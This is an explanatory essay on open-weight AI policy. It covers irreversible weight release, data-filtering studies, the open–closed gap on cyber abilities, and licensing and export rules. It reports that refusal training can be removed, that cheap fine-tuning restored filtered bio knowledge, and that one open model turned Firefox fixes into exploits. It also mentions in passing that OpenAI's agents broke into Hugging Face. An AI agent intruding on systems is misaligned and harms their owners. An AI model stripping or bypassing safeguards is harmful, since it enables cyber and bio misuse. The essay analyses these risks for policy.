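When a developer publishes a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, whoever downloads them decides who may use the model and which safeguards to run. The developer therefore can't promise to keep running its own classifiers, a promise OpenAI can make to the Pentagon because its models stay in the cloud.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

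*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently loses when it releases a model's weights. The developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the effects of refusal training.

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer within hours of receiving the government's order. If it had published the weights three days earlier, the order might have stopped further downloads from official sites, but people would have kept the copies they had already downloaded.

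The developer still decides about access, but only once. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners. During those weeks it had much the same control over GLM-5.3 as Anthropic had over Mythos. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

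Because nobody can undo a release, a developer should delay it on weaker suspicion than would justify shutting down a hosted model. Let $s$ again be the probability of a serious danger, $R$ the harm it would allow in one day, and $L$ the loss from a day without the model. Another day of the June shutdown was worthwhile while $sR > L$, since officials could reconsider the next day. With published weights, the harm continues for $T$ days, until similar models are so common that one more makes no difference. If a delay of $D$ days would reveal the danger and stop the release, waiting is worthwhile when

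$$sRT > LD.$$

If $T$ is 180 days and $D$ is 14, the delay is justified once $sR$ exceeds about 8% of $L$. This assumes the developer would cancel the release if the tests went badly, but Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance, which suggests it expected to publish.

Publishing a model's weights also has lasting benefits. AISI points out that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

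### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Users can undo safeguards that a developer adds at the end of training, so some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and Oxford, trained some models on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dual-use biology removed.

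A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and let through the roughly 91% that contained few or none. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training.

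That resistance is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable text to be a greater obstacle than computing, because the makers of the dataset they used reported spending over $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who has computing power but lacks the expertise to assemble the data.

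A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as through a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made this harder. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers note that people who can find this information could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

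The experiment used fairly weak models and harmless substitute questions, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues think the method suits precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Filtering is probably also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because writing and repairing programs requires many of the same skills as finding flaws in them.

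### Filtering in biological models

Developers have already filtered the training data of specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of whether the effect of that exclusion lasts. The tests compare the model's abilities before and after further training on viral sequences. According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers found that such training improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to say how much the exclusion achieved.

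Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, avoided this problem by training the same protein model, ESM-2, on filtered and unfiltered data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter larger models. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

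Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost at most about $80 in computing. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data. The data may be easier to get than it would be for language models, since protein models learn from sequences that scientists already share in databases.

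Filtering withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, as Anthropic's June block on biology did. Anthropic could later make exceptions for approved scientists, but a developer can't do this with a published model that never learned the material. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that could help by confining dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, similar to the separate module Wybitul proposed. The developer can then publish the model without those parameters and give the complete version to trusted users, though somebody would still have to decide whom to trust.

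### How far open models are behind

The delay gained by restricting a hosted model depends on how soon people can download a similar one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models since January had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

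AISI published its estimate for cyber abilities in July. Both AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains the newest cyber estimate, dated 16 October.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
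| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure is longer, but the two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened again. A single test can also suggest that there is no gap. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Axios reports.

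AISI's longer figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack without help. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. Unlike well-defended real networks, the simulated ones have no defenders who respond to the attack. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

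AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the jump in ability seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of these tasks.

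Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### What the time is worth

These estimates suggest that restricting a hosted model is most useful for roughly the first four to seven months and prevents much less after that. Its value depends on what people do in that time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that they repair half of the remaining known flaws every three months. About 40% would still be open after four months, and about 20% after seven.

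A security fix protects users only once they install it. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Software makers could use the time gained from a restriction to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as to find more flaws.

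Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, so a lag of four to seven months would have put a comparable open model between August and November. Glasswing's partners used that time to find thousands of serious flaws, although many still needed repair. By December, however, Congress had passed no law on who may use such models, and the government had not published its framework for reviewing them.

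A legislature can hardly finish within such a period if it starts when the model appears. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to entry into force. A statute would have to set out in advance what happens when any model reaches a certain level of ability, so that officials only have to apply it. Without such a rule, each new restriction can again postpone the decision, and open models may catch up before anyone makes it.

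Blocking requests to a hosted model prevents less harm once a comparable open model exists, as Anthropic argued in June about flaws that weaker models could find. It still prevents some, because running a large model takes hardware and skill that some attackers lack. But a developer that never reconsiders its blocks will eventually inconvenience its own customers by withholding capabilities that attackers can get by downloading an open model.

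### Openness as an answer to who should have access

Supporters of open models can reply that publication is the fairest way to settle who gets access, because everyone gets the model. Nobody has to prove their nationality, belong to a large institution or have contacts at the White House. A company can't withdraw the model from a user it dislikes, and a government can't cut off a Canadian hospital that already has a copy.

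Open-weight models have helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, told the same outlet that this was overstated. A hospital can't change its defences as fast as a ransomware gang can change its tactics, which can take only a week.

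Publishing a model's weights gives everyone equal access to them, but the developer alone decides whether to publish. People who will never use the model may still be harmed by its misuse, and they have no say. Publication isn't a collective decision in the sense used here, because it follows no public process and no later legislature can reverse it.

A single developer can also publish its model even if every other developer with a similar one judges publication too dangerous. Suppose ten companies have similar models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

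Keeping a model closed is also one company's decision, as when Anthropic left some organisations out of Glasswing. Unlike a release of weights, that decision can be reversed, because Anthropic can admit those organisations later and a law could require it to. This difference favours caution with the most dangerous models. It gives little reason to restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, and the case for opening such models is strong.

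### Thresholds, licences and the rules in 2026

Critics like Papadatos would withhold only dangerous capabilities, which requires someone to set a threshold and test models against it. A licensing law would require a developer to show that its model fell below the threshold before publishing it. Regulators can act against a hosted model after its launch, but they have to decide about an open model before its release, when they know least about how people will use it.

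A national licence would also bind only developers under that country's jurisdiction. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If the United States required licences and China did not, attackers could download a Chinese model, while American users would have fewer domestic ones to choose from. The law would delay attackers only while the most capable open model came from an American developer. To do more than that, the United States would need China's agreement.

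The Trump administration has generally favoured openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and treated the decision to release one as fundamentally the developer's. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for American companies to publish more models. Under its proposal, companies that publish capable models on a predictable schedule could cooperate against theft and security threats without breaking antitrust law. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before publication. The paper acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

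The White House's voluntary review of models with dangerous cyber abilities doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. Officials may have left them out because they saw little point in asking Chinese companies to take part. But excluding American developers' open models is hard to justify, because a test before publication is the last chance to stop a dangerous open model, whereas a developer can still switch off a hosted one after release.

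American officials have focused instead on who uses Chinese models. In July they were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In November they were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb says it runs only a few such models, through approved American providers. Hindustan Times reports that the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. These measures might make American businesses less dependent on Chinese technology, but they would not stop criminals from downloading the same models.

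Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a government can block chip shipments but can't stop people from copying model weights. Restricting chips might slow the training of the next open model, but it wouldn't remove one that is already public.

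The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses a systemic risk, in which case its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model. If a developer withdraws a dangerous model at the European Commission's request, copies remain on private computers. The Act's protection against such models therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release.
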